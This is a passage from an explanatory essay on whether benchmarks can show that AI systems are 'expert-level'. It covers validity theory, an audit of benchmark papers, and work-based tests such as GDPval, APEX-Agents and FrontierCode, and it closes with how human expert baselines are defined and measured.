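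A sample of a model's answers can also fit several descriptions of its ability. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives the example of a model that does well on a set of legal questions. The model might be good at legal reasoning in general, at answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit its results on the benchmark, but they imply different results when a lawyer asks for a memo on current law. Adding a thousand more questions of the same kind may not show which description is right.

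The sample reading supports the fourth step, from the field to experts' work, only if the test is itself a sample of that work. The Dutch exam could be interpreted without reference to traits because the applicants would go on to read textbooks and sit exams, as they had done on the test. Vets answer very few multiple-choice questions at work, so someone who says that a high exam score shows the ability to treat horses is again using the exam as a sign, and needs evidence that it is a good sign for AI systems.

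### Validity as an argument

Whether a benchmark needs this extra evidence therefore depends on what people want to conclude from it. Measurement theorists validate tests on this principle, though they have disagreed about the details for seventy years.

Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct such as proneness to anxiety gets its meaning from its relations to other traits and behaviours, which they called a nomological network. Samuel Messick later used "construct validity" to cover every kind of evidence about what a score means, including the consequences of using it.

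Messick also named two faults a test can have, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains. A test can leave out part of the construct, or its scores can depend on something else. One form of the second fault is "construct-irrelevant easiness", where something other than the skill being tested makes items easier for some candidates. The horse exam's fact items are an example, since the AI system could answer them without any skill in horse medicine.

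The four steps from a score to expertise are modeled on Kane's series of inferences. Kane treated validation as an argument for a stated conclusion, with more ambitious conclusions needing more evidence. The psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues proposed a simpler and stricter definition, in which a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores.

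In a recent attempt to apply these ideas to AI, Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim being made. They ask whether it concerns a criterion, which people can measure directly, or a construct, which they can't. "This system will score well on a PhD qualifying exam" is about a criterion. To support it with GPQA scores, a researcher can show that systems with higher GPQA scores also do better on qualifying exams, without deciding what either test measures. "This system can reason scientifically" is about a construct and is much harder to support. One advantage of this approach is that an imperfect benchmark can still be useful, because its owner can look for a narrower claim that the evidence supports.

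Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers should specify what a construct such as reasoning involves before they write questions to test it. When people read that a model can "reason", they expect it to have everything that comes with reasoning in a person. Freiesleben finds Borsboom's account of validity too demanding for AI, because it is unclear what it would mean for reasoning to exist inside a language model. Freiesleben finds Kane's account not demanding enough, because it covers inferences in detail but gives little attention to what researchers are measuring.

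Freiesleben's own procedure has four stages:

1. Draw the network. Reasoning might consist of tasks such as continuing number sequences and solving logic puzzles, and it should go with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.
2. Build a benchmark for each task and validate it separately.
3. Combine the task scores and see whether the expected relations hold across many models.
4. If they don't, revise either the benchmarks or the network.

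The two approaches are more similar than they seem. Salaudeen and colleagues also want a nomological network when a claim is about a construct, and they say the lack of such networks for AI is a serious gap. The two approaches differ mainly on how often researchers can avoid constructs. Salaudeen and colleagues think many practical claims don't need them. Freiesleben focuses on the words people use about AI, most of which, including "knowledge" and "reasoning", name constructs. Freiesleben would also start with a theory of human abilities so that these words keep their ordinary meaning, while Sühr and colleagues would rather develop new constructs that fit AI systems.

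Reynolds adds a problem that can remain after every inference has good support. If C₁ and C₂ are two inferences and Warr(C) means that C is warranted, then:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

We can have good grounds for each of two inferences without having good grounds for chaining them together. Kane wrote that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link, and Reynolds points out that this assumes the links are joined. For example, one study might show that a base model answers legal questions well, and another that a law firm's memos are reliable when its lawyers check the drafts of a research tool built on that model. Both studies are about AI and "legal tasks", but the second tested a different system with human help, so the model's benchmark performance may have contributed nothing to the result. Reynolds gives a real example of such a gap, in which vendors advertised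 legal research software as free of hallucinations because of how they had built it. When researchers tested such tools, they found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

### An example from chemistry

Suppose a developer announces that model M has expert-level knowledge of chemistry. The evidence is an exam with 100 short-answer questions, on which M scored 85% and ten professional chemists averaged 70%.

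The developer might treat "knowledge of chemistry" as a criterion, meaning only that M can answer a certain share of the closed-ended questions used in graduate chemistry courses. In that case someone should compare the exam with the contents of those courses. If it has forty questions on organic chemistry and none on analytical chemistry, the developer has to narrow the claim. With 100 questions, the margin of error around M's score is about 7 points, so its lead over the chemists is probably not luck. New questions in a different format would show whether M depended on the wording or had seen the originals. If M passes these checks, the developer can fairly say that it answers such questions better than those ten chemists did.

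Most readers would take the announcement to mean more than that, because they would think of knowledge as something a chemist has and can use. Knowledge in this sense is a construct. Following Freiesleben, the developer would list what it includes, perhaps recalling the properties of substances, predicting reactions, interpreting spectra and recognising dangerous mixtures, and would need a separate test for each. Scores on these tests should rise and fall together across models, and they should correlate much less with scores on a test of, say, contract law.

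That last prediction is difficult to test, because models trained with more computing power and data tend to do better at almost everything. Sühr and colleagues warn that correlated benchmarks may all be measuring the scale of training. Researchers face the same difficulty when they use factor analysis to look for a few abilities behind many model scores. The method can still produce surprising results, such as one mentioned in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), in which a benchmark for social bias was more closely related to reasoning than to bias.

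Unlike psychologists, AI researchers can experiment on copies of the test-taker. They could give one copy of M extra training in chemistry and another extra training in law. If the exam measures knowledge of chemistry, the first copy's score should rise along with its results on spectra and dangerous mixtures, and the second copy's should hardly change. If the first copy's exam score rose but its other results didn't, the extra training probably just taught it to pass the exam.

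The developer still has to justify the term "expert-level". A chemist who scores 70% almost certainly knows not to pour water into concentrated acid, even though the exam didn't cover it. The developer can't assume that M has the same background knowledge just because it scored 85%. One option is to establish measurement invariance between chemists and AI systems, but that would be a large research project with no agreed method. It would be much easier to ask M about the acid and a few hundred other things that any chemist would know. Direct tests make invariance less important, because it matters most when a score has to stand in for untested abilities. They can't remove the problem entirely, because no list of what chemists know will ever be complete.

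### How often benchmark developers provide the evidence

Bean and colleagues examined how much of this work benchmark developers do. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and a first screening by GPT-4o mini cut these to 522, from which human reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. A team of 29 experts then recorded how each paper defined what it was measuring, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its conclusions.

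Of the 445 papers, 53.4% offered at least some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was claimed to measure. The reviewers were fairly generous about what counted as evidence, accepting, for example, a suggestion that a benchmark's design was closer to what users wanted. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with others that measured something similar, which is the first step in establishing convergent validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so in the rest a reader couldn't easily tell whether one model's lead over another was more than chance.

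About a fifth of the papers didn't define what they were measuring, and 47.8% of the definitions in the rest were of contested concepts. In addition, 38.2% of the benchmarks reused questions from human exams or other existing sources. Bean and colleagues point out that questions from a mathematics competition that bans calculators use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on them won't predict how well it handles large numbers.

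The audit has limitations too. Two reviewers read the same paper in only 46 cases, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The audit leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and it ends before Humanity's Last Exam appeared. A test may also be good even if the paper describing it doesn't discuss validity.

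Bean and colleagues judge that GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, is generally valid as a measure of how well models answer such questions, although contamination has probably raised the scores over time. They are more cautious about using the scores to measure logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and nobody has separated the three skills.

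## The case that only performance on professional work counts

Some researchers think that only a test made of professional work can justify the label "expert-level", because expertise shows in finished work, such as a contract, a budget or a repaired computer program. Many good lawyers would do badly on Humanity's Last Exam, and a system that does well on it may be unable to draft a usable contract.

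One economic argument for this view is that AI systems have passed one celebrated benchmark after another while most industries have changed little. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute this gap to benchmarks that mostly test what a model knows rather than what it can do. The slow change is weaker evidence against exams than it seems, because even an AI system with all of an expert's skills might spread slowly. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues point out in *GDPVAL* that electricity and computers took years or even decades to spread through the economy.

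A better argument is that a test made of professional work can predict later performance, as the Dutch admissions exam does, even if nobody knows which mental trait it measures. This requires the test's tasks to be a fair sample of the job.

### How GDPval compares AI systems with professionals

OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, is the best-known test of this kind. Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US gross domestic product, including manufacturing, health care and finance. In each sector they chose the mainly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total. They had GPT-4o classify the tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, as digital or non-digital. They counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency. The final list had 44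 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

People from these occupations wrote the tasks. They had 14 years of experience on average, and each had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished work that the expert produced. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. There are 1,320 tasks, but the published results come from a subset of 220, five for each occupation.

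Graders from the same occupation read the request and the files, then rank two or more deliverables without being told who or what made them. One comparison takes over an hour. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The graders could sometimes guess which deliverables came from AI, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

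The "win or tie" rate, which is the share of comparisons that the model doesn't lose, is easy to misread. Suppose a system's treatment plans beat the vets' plans in 40 of 100 comparisons, tie in 20 and lose in 40. The system is as good as the vets, but its win-or-tie rate is 60% and its win rate is 40%. A win-or-tie rate of 50% would mean it was slightly worse than the vets. Epoch AI notes that the public GDPval leaderboard reports both measures, so a quoted score is ambiguous unless the measure is named.

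Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. By December 2025, the highest rate was the 70.9% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2, which *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discusses. Newer results are harder to compare with those of professionals. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test and publishes Elo ratings, like those used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, and Claude Fable 5.2 has 1830. On the usual Elo scale, a 36-point gap means the higher-rated system should win about 55% of direct comparisons. Each rating has a margin of error of 26 or 27 points, so the two ranges overlap. Ratings like these show which AI system does better work, but a gap between two systems doesn't show how either compares with a professional.

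### What a win rate leaves out

Work that loses a comparison may still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. About half of the ratings described the work as usable but weaker than the professional's, and roughly 29% called it unfit for use. That last group includes the about 3% of losses that the experts considered catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

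Three per cent of the losses is at most about 2% of everything GPT-5 produced. But a vet who poisoned one horse in fifty would lose her licence, even if her treatment plans were often better than her colleagues'. A win rate would count a plan that poisoned a horse the same as any other loss.

Presentation also affects the results. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files for formatting problems and cut unnecessary words, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Clients care how a report looks, so it is reasonable for graders to care too, but this means a GDPval score partly reflects skills that have little to do with law or medicine.

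Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how much time a professional would save by letting a model try each task first, checking the result and redoing the task herself if the model's work was worse than her own. The expected time is:

E[T] = M + R + (1 − w)H

- M is the time the model takes.
- R is the time the professional takes to review its work.
- w is the model's win rate.
- H is the time the professional would need to do the task herself.

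GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to do a task, and a professional took 109 minutes to review its work or 404 minutes to do the task herself. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so she would have to redo the other 61% of tasks. The total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes per task, which makes her 1.12 times as fast as she would be alone. If she could use GPT-5's work without checking it, she would be 90 times as fast. The review alone takes 27% as long as the task, so a model with a lower win rate than that, such as GPT-4o at 12.5%, would slow her down.

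This estimate is somewhat harsh on the models because it assumes she throws away work she could have used or repaired, but it also ignores the harm from a catastrophic mistake she misses. Even so, a system can match experts on many tasks and still be unable to replace an expert, because somebody has to find out which tasks it got wrong.

### Tests with a fixed standard

A GDPval deliverable only has to be as good as one professional's attempt. Several newer tests grade work against a fixed list of requirements instead, and AI models score much lower on them.

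Agents' Last Exam contains 1,490 tasks from 55 fields of computer-based work. Professionals contributed projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. An AI agent, which is a model with software that lets it use tools and carry out many steps, works on a virtual computer with the profession's usual programs. Scripts mark most of the results. The most common method has a "gate", a condition that the work must meet to get any marks. If an agent plans a path for a metal-cutting machine and the tool would collide with something, the score is zero, however accurate the rest of the path is.

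Sun and colleagues tested agents on about 150 public tasks in three tiers. Near-Term has the easiest tasks, Full-Spectrum includes at least one task from each field, and Last-Exam has the 38 hardest tasks. In the table below, the first figure is the share of tasks on which the agent got full marks, and the figure in brackets is its average mark.

| Agent software and model | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam |
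|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 38.1% (64.7%) | 22.7% (36.0%) | 0.0% (11.2%) |
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 | 34.3% (63.4%) | 20.9% (34.1%) | 0.0% (5.2%) |
| Cursor with Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.9% (61.2%) | 20.0% (37.6%) | 2.6% (11.4%) |

Codex with GPT-5.5 had the best overall result, with full marks on 24.0% of tasks. The 2.6% in the last row is a single task. These figures from June 2026 are out of date, since OpenAI later listed Agents' Last Exam among the tests on which GPT-6 Astra had the best results so far.

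*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) covers fewer professions in more detail. Teams of investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers spent five to ten days acting out projects for imaginary clients. Each project left an average of 166 files, such as emails, spreadsheets and slides. An agent has to find the information it needs in those files to complete a task, such as calculating a company's price-to-earnings ratio from two of the files. The 480 tasks would take a professional an estimated 1.8 hours each.

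Each task had about four criteria written by experts, and an agent passed only if it met all of them. The best agent in the study, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the time. Each agent tried every task eight times. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once on 36.7% of the tasks, but all eight times on only 13.4%. A client would probably care more about the second figure, because she can't tell in advance which attempt will succeed.

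FrontierCode is a computer programming benchmark developed by Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. Its tasks come from open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Maintainers decide which changes to merge. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*) had more than 20 maintainers write tasks and spend over 40 hours on each one. The maintainers divided their requirements into blockers, which would stop them from merging a change, and non-blockers, such as style. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many requirements it meets, with some weighted more than others.

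One task was to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The warnings looked the same to a user, so the change would have passed an ordinary test. The maintainer had made this a blocker because someone might later change where the function sends its output, and the remaining lines of each long warning would then go to the wrong place.

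Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October, with larger tasks and 43% more blockers, which are the maintainers' conditions for merging a change. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, and in November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Since a change that fails a blocker scores zero and no change can score more than 100%, Fable 5.2 must have passed all the blockers at least 49.1% of the time.

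A score of 49.1% may be closer to expert level than it sounds, because experienced programmers often have to revise a change before a maintainer accepts it. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and reviewers often found subtle problems in the originals. Some changes that maintainers accepted might therefore fail the benchmark. Without scores for human programmers, we can't tell how far 49.1% is from theirs.

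### Nine requirements out of ten

How a test treats partial success can greatly affect the score. Suppose three AI systems each write 100 treatment plans for horses, and a vet checks every plan against ten requirements, such as the right drug, the right dose and a date for the next visit. Each system meets 90% of the requirements across its 100 plans.

| System | Pattern of mistakes | Requirements met | Plans that meet all ten |
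|---|---|---|---|
| A | Misses exactly one requirement in every plan | 90% | 0% |
| B | Has a 90% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others | 90% | 35% |
| C | Writes 90 perfect plans and 10 that meet no requirements | 90% | 90% |

System B's result is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. The table shows that a system averaging 90% can score anywhere from 0% to 90% under all-or-nothing marking. The two kinds of marking can also rank systems in opposite orders. If system A improved so that it missed one requirement in only half of its plans, it would meet 95% of the requirements, a higher average than C's, but produce far fewer perfect plans.

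Human experts would lose marks in the same way. A vet with a 97% chance of meeting each requirement would write a perfect plan only 74% of the time. The right comparison for a score of 24% on an all-or-nothing test is therefore what professionals would score under the same marking, which may be well below 100%.

On APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria on the average task and met all of them 24.0% of the time. If it had an independent 39.5% chance of meeting each criterion, it would pass a task with four criteria only about 2% of the time. The actual pass rate is higher partly because 171 of the 480 tasks have only one or two criteria. Successes probably also cluster, as they do for system C, because an agent that understands a task is likely to get several parts of it right.

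Vidgen and colleagues defend all-or-nothing marking by arguing that every criterion is essential, so work that misses one is incomplete. This is reasonable for four criteria, but less so for a long list. *ShellBench* (2026) describes a benchmark, MKA, with 14,284 criteria for 200 tasks, or about 71 per task. A professional who met each of 71 criteria 99% of the time would meet them all on only about half of her tasks. MKA's experts instead gave the criteria different weights.

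The right method depends on whether anyone will check the work. If an experienced vet will read each plan, she can fill in a missing date in a minute, and system A is very useful. If nobody will check the plans, system A is useless and even system C is dangerous. FrontierCode's blockers are a sensible compromise because they let the maintainer decide which mistakes matter most. Separate marks are still worth publishing because they show developers what went wrong. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) makes such detailed marking one of its three principles for designing benchmarks of work.

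### Why the same model gets such different scores

GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval and 23.0% on APEX-Agents. Both tests consist of office tasks that professionals designed, so a reader could take the first score as evidence that GPT-5.2 was an expert and the second as evidence that it was far below expert level.

Task length can't explain this gap, because longer tasks are usually harder and GDPval's tasks take professionals several times as long as those of APEX-Agents. The marking explains some of it, because a report that misses a requirement fails on APEX-Agents but can still win on GDPval if the professional's report has a worse fault.

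The amount of context matters too. A GDPval task comes with about two reference files on average and instructions for using them, while an agent on APEX-Agents has to search through a whole project. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of context by cutting their requests to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find specific data. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests and had particular trouble working out the missing context.

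The task writers for APEX-Agents could also see how leading agents did on draft tasks and make them harder. As with Humanity's Last Exam, some of the low scores therefore result from how people chose the questions.

These causes are usually hard to separate. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on FrontierCode 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, while Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. The reference solutions in the new version change 89% more lines of code, but there are also more blockers, and Cognition hasn't reported the effect of each change separately. We can only say that the combined changes lowered some models' scores much more than others'.

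Supporters of work-based tests also disagree about whose work to include. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) think it is a mistake to choose tasks by their share of the economy, because they expect AI to earn most of its early revenue in a few fields. The best model scores 12% on their benchmark, which covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The leading model can also change with the type of work. Gemini 4 Argon leads with 38.3% on GDP.xlsx, a test of professional spreadsheets that appears on the page for Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 30.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 22.9%, but it is well behind both on FrontierCode 2.0.

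### Whether a set of tasks can stand for a job

Critics object that a task is only part of a job. In a survey by Vidgen and colleagues, 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers said they spent only 47% of their time on core activities such as research and financial modelling. Most of the rest went on meetings, messages, administration and learning. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on conversations, confidential personal data, a company's own software or extensive unwritten knowledge.

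The tasks are also unusually well defined. A client may not know what she wants, and finding out can be the hardest part of the work. GDPval's graders rated 89% of the requests as about as clear as they would expect in real life, but they were judging written instructions. A professional who receives such instructions at work usually also remembers earlier conversations with the client.

One reply is that tests can include more of this context. APEX-Agents supplies project files, and FrontierCode keeps its instructions short so that an agent has to work out some of the maintainer's wishes from the existing code. Another reply is to narrow the claim. GDPval can support the claim that a system writes financial reports about as well as experienced analysts given the same instructions. This is useful, and no exam could have shown it as directly. But it doesn't follow that the system could do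 an analyst's job. When Epoch AI tried two of the newest models on its own real tasks, neither met the standard for an employee.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) also offers weak evidence that GDPval scores predict something outside the test. It compares departments at OpenAI's business customers and finds that use of the most advanced models tended to grow faster where GPT-5.6 had improved more on the relevant GDPval tasks. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34 across 19 departments. A correlation of that size accounts for about 12% of the variation and could easily arise by chance with so few departments. People may also use a model more even if its work is not as good as an expert's.

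A few tasks can't cover a profession. GDPval's subset of 220 tasks covers 208 of the 1,470 separate tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted in O*NET, or about 14%. Five tasks for nurses can't include many rare emergencies, whereas an exam can cover hundreds of them in an afternoon. Nurses would have reason to worry about working with a system that did well on five nursing tasks but badly on a broad nursing exam. So the claim that only performance on professional work counts seems too strong, even for people who mainly care about work.

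### Who marks the work and who builds the tests

Expert marking is slow. If graders made GDPval's 1,980 comparisons for a model one at a time, they would need about 2,000 hours. Three experts judge each deliverable, and experts often disagree about which of two pieces of work is better, so a different panel could produce a somewhat different score.

Language models can do some of this marking cheaply when experts have written precise criteria. Vidgen and colleagues compared their AI judge with human experts on 747 decisions about whether an agent's work met a criterion. The judge made 11 mistakes, an accuracy of 98.5%. This is good evidence that it applied the criteria correctly, but it can't show that the experts chose the right criteria. As a check, other experts did 96 of the tasks from scratch, and the researchers found minor problems in 10% of them. They then applied the same fixes to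 the rest of the benchmark.

Many of the companies that build these tests have a financial interest in the results. OpenAI develops some of the models that GDPval ranks. Mercor, which built APEX-Agents, recruits professionals to produce training and test data for AI developers. Fourteen data companies contributed to SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*. A model developer would generally like high scores, but a data company may benefit from low ones, because developers whose models fail at legal work have a reason to buy more examples of it.

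The published results don't always favour the company that built the test. Claude Opus 4.1, a competitor's model, came first in OpenAI's own paper. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026) announced a coding model that scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1. The following month, Cognition reported that SWE-2 scored 23.9% on version 2.0, dropping from third to sixth among the eight models compared. Cognition deserves some credit for publishing this. The drop might mean SWE-2's training had suited the older tasks unusually well, which is a reason to be cautious when a company reports its own model's score on its own test.

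Outsiders can check a test more thoroughly if they can see the tasks, but then developers can train on them. Mercor published all 480 tasks with their criteria and model answers. Cognition keeps its tasks private, so other researchers can't easily look for unfair blockers. Sun and colleagues published 150 of the 1,490 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a project led by the University of California, Berkeley. They plan to replace those 150 over time with tasks from the private set.

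## Who counts as an expert, and how human baselines are measured

Exams and work tests both rely on human experts, either to write the tasks or to set the standard for AI systems. Researchers choose these experts in different ways, and the choice can determine whether a system counts as "expert-level". For example, a developer claiming that a system matches a horse vet could compare it with newly qualified vets, vets whom other vets call for advice, or the most accurate vet in the country.

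### Four definitions of an expert

AI researchers often define experts by their credentials. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biology skills relevant to biosecurity, recruited people with a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. *SciPredict* (2026) tests whether AI systems can predict the results of scientific experiments. In its human comparison group, 74.4% had doctorates, 17.9% had master's degrees and 7.7% had bachelor's degrees. The researchers also matched people to questions in their own specialties.

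Another definition relies on recognition by peers. Psychologists who study firefighters or nurses at work often have no test scores, so they ask coworkers who is good. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives the example of a fire captain whose colleagues say a fire would have spread less if that captain had been in charge.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), defines levels of performance by percentile. A system is "Competent" if it performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the relevant skill at all, so a test of written English would compare the system only with people who are literate and fluent in English.

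It is often unclear who counts as skilled. Suppose 1,000 people in a county can treat a horse's minor injuries, and the best 100 of them are vets. A system that outperforms the other 900 but none of the vets is at the 90th percentile of the whole group, so it counts as Expert. If only vets count as skilled, the same system isn't Competent. A system that outperforms 90 of the 100 vets is Expert among vets and Exceptional in the whole group.

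Researchers measuring general intelligence often compare AI with a much broader group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult". These choices are reasonable for that purpose, but a system could beat nearly all such adults at horse medicine and still be worse than any vet.

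The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson preferred to define an expert by measured performance, as someone who repeatedly does better than others on tasks that represent the field, such as choosing the best move in positions from real chess games. This definition takes the most work to apply, because someone has to build the tasks and test people on them. It is also the closest to how benchmarks test AI systems.

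### Why credentials and performance can differ

The choice between the four definitions matters because they can pick out different people. Ericsson (2006), in *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice*, reviews many cases of this. Experienced programmers were not always better than computer science students at programming tasks. Physics professors at Berkeley did not consistently beat students on introductory physics problems. The length of clinical psychologists' training and experience was unrelated to how well they treated patients. Wine experts who couldn't see the label described and distinguished wines only slightly better than regular drinkers did. General physicians even became less accurate at diagnosing heart sounds and X-rays the longer they had been out of training.

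In *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*, Ericsson argues that nobody reaches the highest level in a field without long experience. He also notes that medical specialists are far more likely than advanced medical students to diagnose a disease correctly, and that chess masters almost always beat recreational players.

Kahneman and Klein offer an explanation for the difference between fields. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement and Klein for studying the skill of professionals such as firefighters, and they had expected to disagree. They concluded that people develop skilled intuition only when their surroundings contain reliable clues to what will happen and they have enough opportunity to learn those clues. For example, a nurse who has cared for hundreds of newborns can learn the early signs of an infection, but a stock trader can't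 learn to predict share prices from public information in the same way, because current prices already reflect that information.

Professionals can be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A licence to practise covers both tasks, so it can't show which of them a person does well.

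How much "expert-level" means depends on how much better a field's experts are than other people. In a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, highly educated specialists were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. An AI system that matched those specialists would count as "expert-level" if experts are defined by their credentials, but it would have achieved very little. Matching a chess grandmaster is a much greater achievement, because grandmasters are far better than other people at chess.

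Ericsson's theory of how people become experts is more controversial. He held that deliberate practice, meaning effortful training aimed at particular weaknesses, matters more than other kinds of experience. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* cites results in which performance correlated nearly as strongly with other purposeful practice (0.51) as with deliberate practice (0.56). But the case for measuring performance directly doesn't depend on how people acquired their skill.

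### Measuring judgement without an answer key

Measuring performance is hard when nobody knows the right answers. No answer key exists for the proper length of a prison sentence or the quality of a film review. In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), Weiss and Shanteau proposed a measure for such cases, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index. It rests on two things that any good judge should do, which are to respond differently to different cases and to respond similarly to the same case on different occasions:

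CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

To calculate it, researchers show a judge each case at least twice. Discrimination is the mean square between cases, which measures how far apart the judge's average ratings of different cases are. Inconsistency is the mean square within cases, which measures how much the judge's ratings of the same case vary.

Suppose three vets watch videos of three horses walking and rate each horse's lameness from 0 to 10. They see every video twice, in shuffled order. A pressure plate, which measures how a horse distributes its weight across its legs, later gives the true severities as 2, 5 and 8.

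| Vet | Horse 1 (true 2) | Horse 2 (true 5) | Horse 3 (true 8) | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 3 | 4, 6 | 7, 9 | 18 | 2 | 9 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 2, 6 | 3, 7 | 4, 8 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| Clara | 7, 9 | 4, 6 | 1, 3 | 18 | 2 | 9 | 4.3 |

Anna's average ratings for the three horses are 2, 5 and 8, and her overall average is 5. The squared distances from 5 are 9, 0 and 9, which add up to 18. We multiply this by 2, because she rated each horse twice, and divide by 2, which is one less than the number of horses. Her discrimination is therefore 18. Each of her six ratings is 1 point from her average for that horse, so the squared distances add up to 6. Dividing by 3, the number of ratings minus the number of horses, gives an inconsistency of 2. Her CWS is 18 / 2 = 9.

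Ben's ratings of the same horse differ by 4 points, while his averages for different horses are close together, so his CWS is only 0.25. Clara has the same CWS as Anna, but she ranks the horses backwards. Perhaps she mistakes nervousness for lameness, and the soundest horse is the most nervous. She distinguishes the horses clearly and consistently, but by the wrong feature. Ben's ratings are closer to the truth than hers on average, even though his CWS is 36 times lower.

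For this reason, Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, describe a high CWS as necessary for expertise but not sufficient. They tested the index on two tasks with known answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and 12 experienced golfers putted towards a target. Rankings by CWS and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf. That is fairly good for an index that doesn't use the right answers, but too weak to identify the best performer with confidence. Ranking people by how close they came to the group's average response worked better on both tasks, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.89, but this method would fail if most of the group shared Clara's mistake.

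Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins found less encouraging results in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*. Qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rated the risk of flying in various weather conditions. The three groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly, and flight experience was unrelated to the scores. The index may have failed to detect a real difference, or years of flying may do little to improve this kind of judgement. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need another way to tell which pilots judge weather well. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that testing the index on professionals is circular, because it requires some prior idea of who the experts are.

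The index could help researchers exclude poor judges from a human baseline in fields without answer keys. It would be a bad way to compare people with AI systems, because a program set to always give the same output for the same input has an inconsistency of zero. Its CWS would be infinite as long as it didn't give every case the same rating, even if its ratings were as wrong as Clara's.

### Three human scores on GPQA Diamond

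The human baseline on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science exam, depends heavily on who is tested. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places human groups and AI models on a common capability scale and lists three human scores for GPQA Diamond.

| Group | Score |
|---|---|
| Original experts, with or pursuing a PhD in the question's field | 81.2% |
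| PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI | 69.7% |
| Skilled non-experts, with or pursuing a PhD in another field | 21.9% |

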